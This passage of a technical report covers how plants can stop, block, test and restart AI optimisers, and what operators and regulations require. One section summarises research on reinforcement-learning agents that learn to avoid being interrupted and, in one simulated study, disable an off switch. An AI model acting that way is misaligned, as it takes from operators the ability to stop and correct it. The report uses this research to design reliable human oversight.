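If the connection fails at 3 a.m., there may be nobody on watch to press the button. The heartbeat lets the plant controller disengage the optimiser automatically.

Ordinary plant equipment already has a version of this. According to the forum answer, a DeltaV block can leave remote control if an outside program has not changed its setpoint within a set time. Honeywell's SLG 700 manual describes similar time limits for lost communication. *Parameter description*, a manual page for a valve device, lists a separate setting for what the device does when the time runs out. Engineers need to choose that setting carefully, since holding the last output was the wrong response for Rezabek's heater.

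These timers don't suit every optimiser. A one-minute timer would run out between setpoints that arrive every five minutes. If the timer resets only when the setpoint changes, an optimiser that correctly holds it constant for an hour appears to have failed.

A separate counter avoids both problems. Suppose the optimiser adds one to the counter every ten seconds, and the controller disengages the optimiser if the counter hasn't changed for 35 seconds. The optimiser then stays engaged if two messages in a row are lost, but not if three are. A shorter time-out would detect failures sooner but cause more unneeded stops on an unreliable connection.

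A communications program might keep the counter running after the program that calculates settings has frozen. The calculating program should therefore also mark each completed decision, even a decision to change nothing. With a five-minute cycle, the controller could disengage the optimiser after 12 minutes without a decision.

Neither signal shows that the optimiser is using fresh readings. Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER, the program in the Trane trials, filled short gaps in a sensor's data by looking back over a configurable period. This is reasonable for a single missing reading, but an optimiser could keep sending a normal heartbeat while working from old data. The plant should therefore also limit the age of the readings the optimiser uses.

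After a brief loss of connection, the optimiser can resume automatically once the heartbeat has been steady for several minutes. But if a person has stopped it, it must stay off, even when the connection later fails and recovers.

### Several optimisers and single variables

Where several optimisers act on one unit, the main control should block them all. If one program runs the chillers and another runs the cooling towers, and the operator stops only the first, the second will respond to the fallback's settings, perhaps in a way nobody has tested. Separate switches are useful for maintenance, but an operator in a hurry should not have to work out which program is at fault. Each setpoint should also accept commands from only one optimiser, because otherwise blocking one may leave another in control of it.

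When only one setting is wrong, the operator can take back that setpoint without disengaging the whole optimiser, because each control block has its own mode. But an optimiser usually chooses its settings as a combination. BCOOLER, for example, chose 12 actions at a time. The remaining settings may therefore not suit the one the operator changes.

Suppose water leaves the chillers at 7 °C and returns at 12 °C. An optimiser lowers the supply temperature to 6 °C, so each litre can carry 20 per cent more heat, and slows the pumps by a sixth. If an operator has fixed the supply temperature at 7 °C, only the pump speed changes, and the building loses about a sixth of its cooling.

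The controller must report which setpoints the operator has taken back, and the optimiser must treat them as fixed when it chooses the others. Engineers can also group setpoints that depend on each other, such as temperature and flow, so that the operator takes back both at once. If no permitted combination of setpoints remains, the whole optimiser should disengage. An optimiser that can't work with a fixed setpoint shouldn't offer partial disengagement.

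### Buttons, displays and passwords

A physical button still works when the screen freezes, and operators can find it without opening a menu. An on-screen button is cheap to add at every workstation. A control room can have both, as long as each one acts on the plant controller, not the supplier's dashboard.

The physical button should have a different colour and shape from an emergency stop, which is red on a yellow background, so that people are less likely to press the wrong one in an emergency. A label such as "Optimiser off: plant keeps running" would also help.

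A hinged cover or a recessed button prevents most accidental presses. An "Are you sure?" prompt delays every real stop, and people soon learn to click through it. Light protection is enough for the stop control, but the restart control needs more.

The display should show, beside each setpoint, whether the optimiser, the fallback or an operator controls it, and since when. A single indicator for the whole plant can mislead, because it may show the optimiser as on when an operator has taken back half its setpoints.

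A physical stop button in the control room should work without a password, though security staff may want one, because an operator who has to log in loses time and may have forgotten the password. The control room door can provide the security instead. A stop sent over the network should require a login in advance, because an intruder could otherwise switch the optimiser off from anywhere. Restarting should require a named account wherever the person is. This arrangement relies on a fallback that can meet the plant's load without the optimiser, since otherwise an intruder who stops the optimiser can do real damage.

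### Switching the optimiser back on

Like an emergency stop, the disengagement should stay latched until somebody deliberately releases it. Neither a restarted server nor a software update should release it. Before releasing it, someone should record the cause, which determines how much checking is necessary:

- After an accidental press, the operator on shift can restart the optimiser once the readings, limits and heartbeat look normal.
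- After a sensor fault, a technician should repair the sensor and compare it with another before the shift supervisor approves the restart.
- If the optimiser behaved in a way nobody can explain, it should stay off until an engineer has investigated. The engineer and the person responsible for the plant should both approve the restart.

The supplier can advise but shouldn't be able to restart the optimiser alone, because the supplier may not know what people are doing on site. Approval to restart should be quick in the first case, since operators who expect a long process may hesitate to stop the optimiser.

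In the Trane trials, BCOOLER's early prediction models often relied on the plant's condition alone, without accounting for the actions they were supposed to evaluate. Their average errors were still small because the old rules had seldom varied their actions. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote tests based on relationships that experts knew, such as how energy use changes when one chiller runs instead of two at low load. The combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. Engineers could repeat such tests on a learned program after any stop that a bad prediction may have caused.

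The next step could be what Naug and colleagues call shadow mode, in which the program receives live readings and calculates settings, but the system only logs those settings and compares them with the existing controller's. They plan to use it before first deployment, followed by supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant. The same sequence would suit a restart after an unexplained fault. Shadow mode can reveal strange settings, but not how the plant would have responded to them.

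Stricter checks also reject good controllers. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which studies learned control of continuous processes, measures "false go" (wrongly clearing a controller to run) and coverage (broadly, the share of cases it clears). In its comparison, ordinary predictive control had a false-go rate of 18.7 per cent and coverage of 93.2 per cent. A more cautious version reduced false go to 11.2 per cent, but coverage fell to 71.4 per cent. A plant with a good fallback can usually accept lower coverage because it can run on the fallback while it waits.

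The transfer back to the optimiser should be bumpless too, because the settings it was using before the stop may no longer suit the plant.

### How stops can distort learning

A program that learns from operation may also learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it has more incentive to stay indoors, although nobody intended to change its task.

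The same thing could happen in a cooling plant. Suppose an optimiser makes decisions over two hours. Normal cooling saves 6 units of energy in total. Letting the water warm saves nothing in the first hour but allows the optimiser to save 10 in the second. Operators distrust the warm water, so half the time they stop the optimiser at the start of the second hour, and the fallback then saves nothing.

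Two standard learning methods value the warm option differently. Both keep an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation. They update it towards these targets, where r is the immediate reward and γ is the weight given to later rewards:

Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q available in the next situation)

Sarsa: r + γ × (Q of the action actually taken next)

With γ = 1, Q-learning gives the warm option a value of 0 + 10 = 10. Sarsa averages the uninterrupted and interrupted cases and gives it 5. Since normal cooling is worth 6, the Sarsa program learns to avoid warm water, the situation in which people stop it.

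Orseau and Armstrong call a program safely interruptible if it still learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains it if updates during an interruption use an action the program would have chosen, rather than the one forced on it.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested several methods in small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor could interrupt the program unless the program first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone. It was disabled by a version of Sarsa that learned from the executed actions, and by evolution strategies, which try out whole control rules and keep those with the highest total reward. An industrial optimiser that can write only to setpoints cannot disable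 the button, but it could still learn to avoid conditions in which operators tend to press it.

A safely interruptible optimiser ignores stops when it learns, so it can repeat a choice that the operator was right to stop. If the warm water really was dangerous, the optimiser would keep choosing it, and engineers must then add a limit or correct the reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that a program that ignores oversight at least makes a badly designed reward obvious, because the supervisor keeps having to step in.

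The proof also requires the system to ignore some presses, with a probability that shrinks over time, to guarantee that it explores every situation. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's formulas, a press takes effect with probability 1 − c/log(t), where t is the number of decisions so far. With c = 1 and a decision every five minutes, the system would still ignore about 9 per cent of presses after a year. No plant should copy this condition, because its stop must work every time, even if the optimiser then never learns about some situations.

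Several optimisers can distort one another's learning even if each would be safely interruptible alone. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The front car's passenger often brakes by hand, but not when the car behind is too close. The rear car therefore learns to follow closely, and the front car's passenger becomes afraid to brake. In a plant, a cooling-tower optimiser could similarly learn from the times operators stop the chiller optimiser.

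One proposed remedy is to signal every interruption to all the learning programs and remove those records from the training data. The proof that this works assumes that the interruption does not depend on the outcome of the action, but plant operators often press the button because they have seen a bad outcome. Suppose a setting causes overheating in 10 hours out of 100, and operators stop the optimiser each time. If engineers delete those 10 hours, the remaining data show no overheating, and the setting looks safe. Engineers should flag such records instead of deleting them, and keep the readings up to the stop.

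The log must also record both the action the optimiser requested and the one the plant carried out. If it records "run warm" for an hour when the fallback was in control, even Q-learning will undervalue the warm option. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that methods that learn from their own current behaviour need the requested action stored when a safety filter changes it. It also warns that a program trained behind a filter may come to depend on it.

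### Which industrial optimisers this affects

A program with frozen settings can't learn from stops, and neither can predictive control with a fixed model. Learning from stops becomes a problem when engineers retrain or retune either one on operating data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that programs trained on old records become online control systems once they start collecting new data, and must then meet the safety requirements for such systems.

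When an optimiser is retrained daily, as in the Trane trials, an emergency stop can subtly distort its training data. BCOOLER learned from the energy use and sensor readings that followed each action, typically over 15 minutes. If an operator stops such a program five minutes after a bad action and the fallback cools harder, the remaining ten minutes of readings reflect the fallback's cooling. The bad action may then appear to use more energy and cause less heating than it would have. Engineers can prevent this by excluding prediction periods that cross a handover from the training data, while keeping the readings for investigation.

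Programs that learn continuously from the actions carried out are more likely to learn to avoid being stopped, as are methods that score whole periods of operation, because a stop lowers the score of everything that led to it.

To find out whether a plant has this problem, a buyer should ask whether the program changes after installation, which data it uses and how it treats records from before and after a stop. The label "reinforcement learning" is not a reliable guide. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists Google's data centres among the technique's uses, along with gas turbines, building cooling and telecommunications sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be predictive control.

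### Testing the time from press to block

The main thing to measure is how long the optimiser keeps write access after someone presses the button. An optimiser that writes every five minutes writes too rarely for this test, so engineers can use a test program with the same access rights to write a changing number to a spare setpoint ten times a second. If someone presses the button at 10:00:00.0, and the controller accepts the write at 10:00:00.6 but rejects the next at 10:00:00.7, the block took between 0.6 and 0.7 seconds. All the times must come from the same clock.

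A limit of one second would be ample for chilled water, but an optimiser that moves valves every second needs a faster block. The following intervals are a reasonable starting point:

| When | Test | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use and after any change to the control path | Every button, route and setpoint, including with a frozen optimiser, a cut connection and a delayed message | The longest time to loss of write access, and any write accepted afterwards |
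| Every night, automatically | Blocking the spare setpoint | The time, compared with previous nights |
| Every month, before a day on the fallback | A real press by the operator on shift | Time to loss of write access, time to confirmation, and whether the fallback started |
| Every three months | Loss of the heartbeat | Time from the last signal to disengagement |
| Every year | Partial disengagement, and a full stop and restart with all optimisers running | Any setpoint that changed unexpectedly, and any old command that reappeared |

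The automatic nightly test does not check the button or its wiring, so it can't replace the monthly button press. But monthly tests alone provide little statistical evidence of reliability. After 12 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 successful nightly tests in a row, the failure rate of the parts they check could be no higher than about 1 per cent, at the same confidence.

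Tests can also affect an optimiser that learns. If they always happen at 10 a.m. on Tuesdays, a program that uses the time as an input could learn the pattern. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem, since a program should ideally prepare for them without resisting them. Engineers can vary the time of the monthly test and flag its records for exclusion from the training data.

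## When an operator should stop the optimiser

A control that blocks the optimiser within a second helps only if somebody presses it in time. Three kinds of event can give an operator reason to press it. A reading may cross a limit at which the plant's procedures require a stop. A known warning sign may appear, and the operator must judge how serious it is. Or the optimiser may do something that nobody on shift can explain.

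Because research on when to disengage AI optimisers is scarce, much of the answer has to come from process-safety practice, simple probability and laboratory studies of control rooms.

### Limits that leave no discretion

With a fixed limit, the operator does not have to decide whether a reading is serious, because engineers decided that earlier, when nobody was under pressure. For example, they might let an optimiser run a reactor at up to 84 °C, tell operators to disengage the optimiser at 87 °C and set the safety trip at 95 °C. The gap between 84 °C and 87 °C matters because the optimiser may often run the reactor close to 84 °C. If operators had to disengage it at 84.1 °C, they might do so every day until they stopped taking the limit seriously.

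The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2015) describes two accidents in different types of plant. In both, the process had exceeded its specified safe limits before the accident, and people had come to accept the abnormal conditions. AIChE's rule is that operators must always shut down at the value given in the procedures. Each exception that ends well, perhaps only by luck, makes the next one easier to justify.

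A written limit is only an estimate of where danger begins. *Learning From All Operations* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2022) uses the example of an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes at which it can fly safely. The envelope exists whether or not anyone has understood it correctly. It depends on both speed and altitude, so a speed that is safe at one altitude may be unsafe at another. Similarly, a reactor may be safe at 83 °C with full coolant flow and at 75 °C with 60 per cent flow, but not at 83 °C with 60 per cent flow. An optimiser searches through such combinations and may find one that breaks no single limit but that nobody has tested.

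### Warning signs that call for judgement

Operators therefore also need a list of signs that something may be wrong even when every reading is within its limits. The signs below are based on how optimisers work rather than on accident statistics, so each plant should adapt them to its own history.

A sensor's reading may differ from those of its neighbours. Suppose three thermometers on the same water main read 7.1, 7.2 and 5.4 °C. If the optimiser relies on the third, it will let the water get warmer than it should. Whether the gap is new matters more than its size. In the Trane trials, the optimiser had learned to allow for a chiller thermometer that read about 1.1 °C high, but it could not have learned to allow for a gap that had just appeared.

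One setpoint pinned at its limit is often normal, because the most profitable setting is often the most extreme one allowed. Several pinned at once, or one pinned where the operator has never seen it before, may mean that the optimiser has no adjustments left that would correct a problem. An example is a reactor that keeps getting hotter when the coolant flow is already at its maximum.

Oscillation can start when an optimiser acts faster than the plant responds. If a temperature takes 20 minutes to respond and the optimiser acts every five minutes, it may make four corrections before the first one shows, and then have to reverse them all. Growing swings are urgent because they can become large quickly. If they go from 0.5 to 0.7 to 1.0 °C, at that rate they will be nearly 3 °C three swings later. Disengaging the optimiser also helps identify the cause. If the swings die away, the optimiser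 was probably driving them, and if they continue, a lower-level controller or a sticking valve is more likely.

An unusual feed or equipment state can take the optimiser outside the conditions covered by its model or training data. A refinery, for example, may have received a crude oil it has never processed, or may be running a standby pump with a different capacity. Operators often know about such changes hours ahead and can disengage the optimiser before they happen.

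Maintenance is also usually planned. A technician recalibrating a sensor may feed it false values for ten minutes, and the optimiser will respond to them as if they were real. A plant can make it a fixed rule to disengage the optimiser before such work. Disengaging the optimiser does not protect a technician working on a pump, because another controller or a colleague could still start it. The technician needs to isolate the pump and lock it off.

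A suspected cyber intrusion is different because an intruder may choose the worst moment to act and may falsify the displays. Signs include setpoint changes missing from the optimiser's log, logins at odd hours and unnaturally steady readings. The operator should block the optimiser at the plant controller, disconnect the gateway and ask a colleague to check some gauges in the plant. If the gauge readings differ from those on the screen, the fallback's readings may be false too, and the plant may have to go to manual operation or shut down.

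### Behaviour that nobody can explain

Unexplained behaviour is weak evidence of a fault, because a learned optimiser can be right even when its actions seem strange. At the JSR butadiene column, for example, the valve movements that surprised operators were correct.

Weak evidence can still justify stopping the optimiser when a stop would cause little loss. A plant might give the operator five minutes to find an explanation for the optimiser's behaviour, from the display or from an engineer on call, and require the operator to disengage it if there isn't one. The operator should not have to wait the full five minutes if a reading is moving towards a limit.

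### Weighing the cost of stopping

The strength of evidence an operator needs before stopping the optimiser depends on the cost of stopping and the loss it could prevent. Let p be the chance that a harmful fault is under way, L the loss if it continues, C the cost of stopping, and e the chance that stopping prevents the loss.

Carrying on has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping costs C for certain, and the loss still occurs if there is a fault and the stop fails to avert it. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

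C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p > C / (e × L)

In an invented example, a fault would cause $2 million of damage, and stopping would avert it 80 per cent of the time, so e × L is $1.6 million. If disengaging the optimiser costs $8,000 in lost savings and checks, the threshold is 8,000 / 1,600,000, or 0.5 per cent. If shutting down the plant costs $600,000, the threshold is 37.5 per cent.

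An operator should therefore disengage on much weaker evidence than would justify a shutdown. At a threshold of 0.5 per cent, the operator should leave the optimiser on only if they are at least 99.5 per cent sure that nothing harmful is happening. This conclusion does not depend on precise figures, since the threshold is still only 1 per cent if disengagement averts the damage just 40 per cent of the time.

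The 37.5 per cent figure comes from comparing a shutdown with doing nothing. If disengaging the optimiser would avert the damage just as often, it is the better choice because it costs $592,000 less. A shutdown is worth considering when disengaging would not help, for example because the fallback relies on the same faulty level gauge as the optimiser.

Operators can also check before they act. Suppose a five-minute check would show whether there is a fault, but the delay would reduce e from 0.8 to 0.5. With a 2 per cent chance of a fault, disengaging at once is worth 0.02 × $1.6 million − $8,000, or $24,000 on average. Checking first avoids the cost of a needless stop, but is worth slightly less, at 0.02 × ($1 million − $8,000), or about $20,000. With a 40 per cent chance of a fault and a $600,000 shutdown, stopping at once is worth $40,000 on average and checking first is worth $160,000.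 So it makes sense to disengage before investigating, but to check before an expensive shutdown if there is time.

This arithmetic applies to losses that a company can reasonably express in money. If a machine puts a person in danger, the operator should press the emergency stop without calculating anything. Operators also should not use the formula to justify disregarding a fixed limit, a safety trip or a threshold in official guidance.

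### The time budget

A correct decision can still come too late. For a manual stop to work, four periods must together be shorter than the time to harm:

detection + diagnosis + action + plant response < time to harm

Suppose an optimiser has let a reactor's coolant get too warm, and in 12 minutes the reaction will give off more heat than the cooling can remove. The operator notices the alarm after five minutes, spends three working out the cause, and takes two to disengage the optimiser and correct its last setpoint. The colder coolant then needs six minutes to take effect. The whole response takes 16 minutes, which is four minutes too long.

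Skipping the diagnosis would save three minutes, but the response would still take 13 minutes, which is too long. The stop must therefore be automatic. If the reading crosses its limit after three minutes, and the controller immediately disengages the optimiser and applies a safe coolant setting, the plant will have responded after nine minutes. Engineers need a measurable trigger, because an automatic stop can't depend on somebody judging the optimiser's behaviour to be odd.

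If the plant itself took 13 minutes to respond, even an automatic stop would be too slow. Engineers would then have to detect the problem earlier or tighten the optimiser's operating limits. In the earlier tank example, the tank had room for 20 cubic metres and the operator had two hours. If an optimiser routinely kept the tank fuller, with room for only 2 cubic metres, the same fault would leave the operator 12 minutes.

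### A test of AI advice in a simulated control room

Software might shorten the diagnosis. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI adviser on a simulated plant that made formaldehyde from methanol and air. The plant had 80 alarms, plus irrelevant ones added as a distraction. The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them studying chemical engineering at master's level. Twenty-three worked with on-screen procedures, and the other 25 also saw the adviser's suggestions.

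The adviser first looked for readings that did not fit together by comparing the probability of seeing them all at once with the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a valve is in automatic mode 90 per cent of the time and its flow is low 5 per cent of the time, but both are true only 0.1 per cent of the time. The product is 4.5 per cent, which is 45 times as high, so seeing both suggests a fault. The adviser then looked for a fault that would explain the conflict.

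Next, it forecast the plant's condition for ten minutes, in one-minute steps, and chose the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

Here h stands for each possible state of the plant, and U is the value of the outcome. The researchers put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. The stopping rule above is a simple version of this calculation, with two actions and two possible states. For settings such as nitrogen flow, the adviser gave a range, say 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and a reinforcement-learning program suggested an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value fell outside the range, participants saw only the range.

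Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured how long participants took to make the first move in the procedure, such as switching a valve from automatic to manual, and then to make the main correction. They do not state the unit, but the values fit seconds. These are the averages for 21 people in each group:

| Fault | First move, without advice | First move, with advice | Correction, without advice | Correction, with advice |
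|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure controller fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature controller fails in heat recovery | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The advice clearly made the first move faster for the two nitrogen faults. For the temperature fault, which was the most complicated, the difference could easily be chance (p-value = 0.14). The main correction was clearly faster only when the nitrogen supply failed. For the pressure fault, the standard deviation of the first move with advice was 131, more than the average of 107. Engineers should not use that average as the time budget, because the budget has to allow for slow people.

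The group with advice was faster, but scored lower when researchers interrupted participants to ask what was happening and what would happen next. Participants' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly between groups, so those with advice may not have noticed that they were less aware. They were less frustrated than those without advice, but their overall workload score was not significantly different. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the adviser, and recommend it mainly for situations where there is no time to work through the normal procedures.

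*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) examined the same experiment in more detail. Eye tracking showed that people with advice looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. The plant's final outcomes, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. When alarms piled up during the temperature fault, the group with advice became less accurate. The paper's comparison of the groups found worse situational awareness with advice, although its conclusion claims an improvement.

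Abbas and colleagues also trained a program to predict from live plant and screen data which participants would fail. They report 95.8 per cent accuracy for the temperature fault, but they used the known results to decide which of the program's internal states meant failure, so the figure needs to be confirmed on new people. They propose that the system could offer to take over when the program predicts failure, with the operator's approval. An overloaded operator might be slow to approve, and the time budget would have to include that delay.

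The study is evidence that advice can get people to take manual control sooner, which is close to what disengaging an optimiser requires. But the participants were taking over from ordinary controllers that had failed, and did not have to decide whether to stop an AI optimiser. The researchers had also built the adviser for the three faults they tested. In a real plant, faults would occur that the adviser's designers had not expected, and the adviser might get its readings from the same bad sensor as the optimiser.

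### "When in doubt, stop"

Since both diagnosis and advice can fail, a plant may prefer to tell operators to stop whenever they are in doubt. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The operator's doubt reflects a chance of harm above the threshold for stopping.
2. Stopping costs little compared with the loss it may avert.
3. Stopping does not create a serious danger of its own.
4. The plant can tolerate the unneeded stops that will result.

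If all four conditions are met, the operator should stop the optimiser without waiting to resolve the doubt. Disengaging the optimiser usually meets them when there is a good fallback, but shutting down the plant often does not.

A shutdown can be hazardous. A former employee of a polyethylene plant recalls on Reliabilityweb, a maintenance trade site, that staff were normally very reluctant to shut the unit down because the large pressure changes were hard on the equipment. This is one person's memory. The formula can include such damage. If stopping has a chance q of causing a further loss H, the cost of stopping becomes C + q × H. A 2 per cent chance of a $5 million accident during the shutdown or restart raises the cost in the earlier example from $600,000 to $700,000, and the threshold from 37.5 to about 44 per cent.

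Disengaging the optimiser is also hazardous if the fallback is poor. The owner of the data centre described earlier had installed more servers than the conventional rules could cool. If disengaging the optimiser there on a hot afternoon has a 30 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage, the expected cost of stopping rises from $8,000 to $308,000. The threshold for stopping rises from 0.5 per cent to about 19 per cent, and "when in doubt, stop" becomes bad advice for that afternoon. The remedy is to repair the fallback or remove some of the load, so that operators can again stop the optimiser whenever they are in doubt.

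False alarms are less of an objection than they seem, at least for cheap stops. Suppose a harmful fault occurs on one shift in 1,000. A certain warning sign appears on 60 per cent of the shifts with a fault and 2 per cent of those without one. When the sign appears, the chance of a fault is

0.001 × 0.6 / (0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 2.9 per cent

About 33 out of 34 disengagements would then be unnecessary. But 34 disengagements cost $272,000 and avert $1.6 million of damage on average, so the policy is worthwhile. Shutting the plant down 34 times would avert the same damage but cost more than $20 million.

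The calculation leaves out the effect of repeated false alarms on operators. An operator who has stopped the optimiser unnecessarily 20 times may ignore the sign when the fault is real. Engineers should therefore treat each unneeded stop as a reason to improve the sensor or the alarm, not as the operator's mistake.

Few operators could tell whether an odd valve movement means that p, the chance of harm, is 0.3 or 1 per cent. Engineers can do the calculation beforehand for each listed sign and write down only the action: "If two supply thermometers differ by more than 1 °C and the gap is new, disengage." For behaviour that nobody can explain, a precise estimate matters little when disengaging by mistake costs only $8,000.

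An error in the operator's estimate of the chance of a fault matters much more for a shutdown. If the true chance is 50 per cent and the operator guesses 30 per cent, the operator will keep the optimiser running, although a shutdown would have saved $200,000 on average. The operator could also overestimate the chance by as much. The more expensive the stop, the less sensible it is to leave the decision to one person's estimate during an emergency.

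### Hayes and the line in the sand

One option is to set limits in advance for when the operator should stop the optimiser. Hayes (2012), in *Use of safety barriers in operational safety decision making*, studied how experienced staff made operational safety decisions at a chemical plant, a nuclear power station and an air navigation service. She acknowledges that preset limits often remove the need to weigh safety against production in the moment, but argues that relying on them alone underestimates the professional judgement of operational managers.

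When something abnormal happened, the people Hayes studied set their own limit for that situation, which she calls a "line in the sand". They set this limit before they reached it, and it was separate from the limits in the rulebook. *At the Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter on her nuclear case, describes how shift managers first complied with the station's operating instructions and then drew their line. In *Operational Decision-making in High-hazard Organizations*, Hayes says the advantage of the line is that it applies the team's experience to situations that the people who wrote the rules may not have foreseen.

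The managers judged risk by the state of the safety barriers, the equipment and procedures that stand between a fault and an accident, rather than calculating it from first principles. This is easier than estimating p, and it captures much of the same information. For example, if three independent barriers each fail one time in ten, a fault gets past all of them once in 1,000 times. With one barrier out for repair, it gets past the other two once in 100 times, so the danger is ten times greater. An operator can recognise this increase just by knowing that a barrier is missing.

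With an optimiser, this could work as follows. At 14:00 a standby chiller is out for repair, and the remaining machines are close to full load. No limit has been crossed, so the shift manager decides in advance when to act: "If the supply reaches 8.0 °C, or we lose another chiller, we disengage the optimiser and start moving load off the servers." The manager writes this in the log with the time and tells the operator at the panel. When the supply reaches 8.0 °C at 15:20, the operator does not have to decide again whether to act.

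Hayes proposes making this a formal procedure, similar to a permit to work, so that others can audit the decisions. That would also help with the line's main weakness, which is that whoever drew it can move it. Under production pressure, 8.0 °C can become 8.3 °C and then 8.6 °C, much as people stopped treating the limits in AIChE's two accidents as binding. A plant could require a second person's agreement to relax a line, while letting anyone on shift tighten it.

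Her findings come from experienced senior staff who were not watching an AI optimiser. An operator in their first year at the panel may not know which barriers matter, so fixed limits and a short list of warning signs are safer for them, along with a way to disengage the optimiser with little disruption in any other situation.

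## Who may stop the optimiser, and what laws and official guidance require

The shift manager who drew a line at 8.0 °C could also order the operator to act on it, but on a night shift there may be nobody to give the order. Suppose an operator at a chemical plant sees the optimiser raising the flow into a tank at 3 a.m. for no reason she can find. She rings her supervisor and gets no answer. Her decision depends partly on whether she is able to stop the optimiser, whether she is allowed or required to, and whether the company will hold it against her if she is wrong.

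### Ability, permission, duty and protection

An operator can't stop the optimiser herself if the only off switch is in the supplier's dashboard and only her supervisor has the password. Even if the company's procedures give her full authority to stop it, she must first reach someone who can log in.

The operator lacks permission if she can reach the button but the procedure reserves the decision for the supervisor. She must then wait or break a rule, and waiting uses up the time budget. The fuller tank in the earlier example would overflow after 12 minutes. If she notices the fault after five minutes, spends five on the phone and needs three to disengage the optimiser and correct the inflow, she finishes a minute too late. Without the calls, she would finish with four minutes to spare.

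If an operator is able and allowed to stop the optimiser but has no instructions on when she must, she has no duty to stop it and can leave it running without breaking any rule. A duty to stop it needs a trigger she can recognise, such as a fixed limit or a listed warning sign.

She lacks protection if the company can discipline her for an unneeded stop. As the earlier false-alarm calculation showed, a sensible policy can produce mostly unneeded stops, so a company that punishes them would be punishing operators for following it. (Whether formal authority changes what people do under production pressure is a separate question.)

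Giving an operator a duty she can't carry out is especially unfair, because it makes her responsible for an accident she couldn't prevent. A company can do this unintentionally, for example if a software update puts the off switch behind a new login that the night shift doesn't have.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

The official guidance closest to this subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It is for companies that own or run critical infrastructure. It concentrates on machine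 learning, but the agencies note that companies may also apply it to older kinds of automation.

The agencies recommend a failsafe that disengages the AI from any AI-enabled process and returns the process to traditional automation or manual operation. They also advise companies to specify in supplier contracts when AI features can be switched off, "with control given to the operator". In much of the document, however, "operator" means the company, so a contract could follow this advice without giving workers on the night shift the access they need to switch the AI off.

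Companies should also set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs are no longer accurate or safe enough. The agencies don't suggest values, which would have to differ from plant to plant. One plant might require the operator to disengage the optimiser after three predictions in a row miss the actual supply temperature by more than 1 °C, a rule specific enough to follow even on a night shift.

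The agencies want companies to expand their existing safety and incident-response procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and the steps for bypassing or replacing it. The operator would then find the bypass steps alongside her other emergency procedures, without having to search a supplier's manual.

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose manual skills or misread its outputs. They recommend teaching staff the basics of AI and how to check its outputs against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. Staff should also know what to do when the outputs are wrong.

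The agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decisions. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. This advice conflicts with the idea of an optimiser that applies its own settings, but the agencies do not rule such systems out. They suggest safety thresholds and alternative sensor readings as ways to bring a person in. For a plant that changes setpoints every five minutes, these measures are more practical than asking someone to approve 288 decisions a day.

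According to its disclaimer, the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duties. It also does little to protect operators from blame. The agencies recommend defining everyone's responsibilities, partly to avoid confusion and liability after an incident, but clear responsibilities can also make it easier to identify someone to punish. Operators would need a separate promise that the company won't penalise a reasonable stop.

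### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains binding rules on stopping AI systems, but they apply only to those the Act classifies as high-risk.

Article 14 concerns the system's design. The provider, usually the developer or supplier, must enable the people overseeing the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

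Article 14 does not specify what counts as a safe state for an optimiser. An optimiser halts when it stops sending commands, but in the tank example its last setpoint would still cause an overflow. A buyer should therefore write into the contract what the plant must do after the stop, including which fallback takes over and what happens to the setpoints already in force.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If the night-shift operator oversees the optimiser, a rule that she may not stop it without her supervisor's consent is hard to reconcile with this duty. If the company says it assigned oversight to the supervisor instead, it would have difficulty showing that its oversight works at night when the supervisor does not answer the phone.

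Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. This duty falls on the company, which can carry it out at 3 a.m. only if someone on shift is authorised to act for it. Neither article protects that person from being disciplined for an unneeded stop.

### Whether an energy-saving optimiser is high-risk

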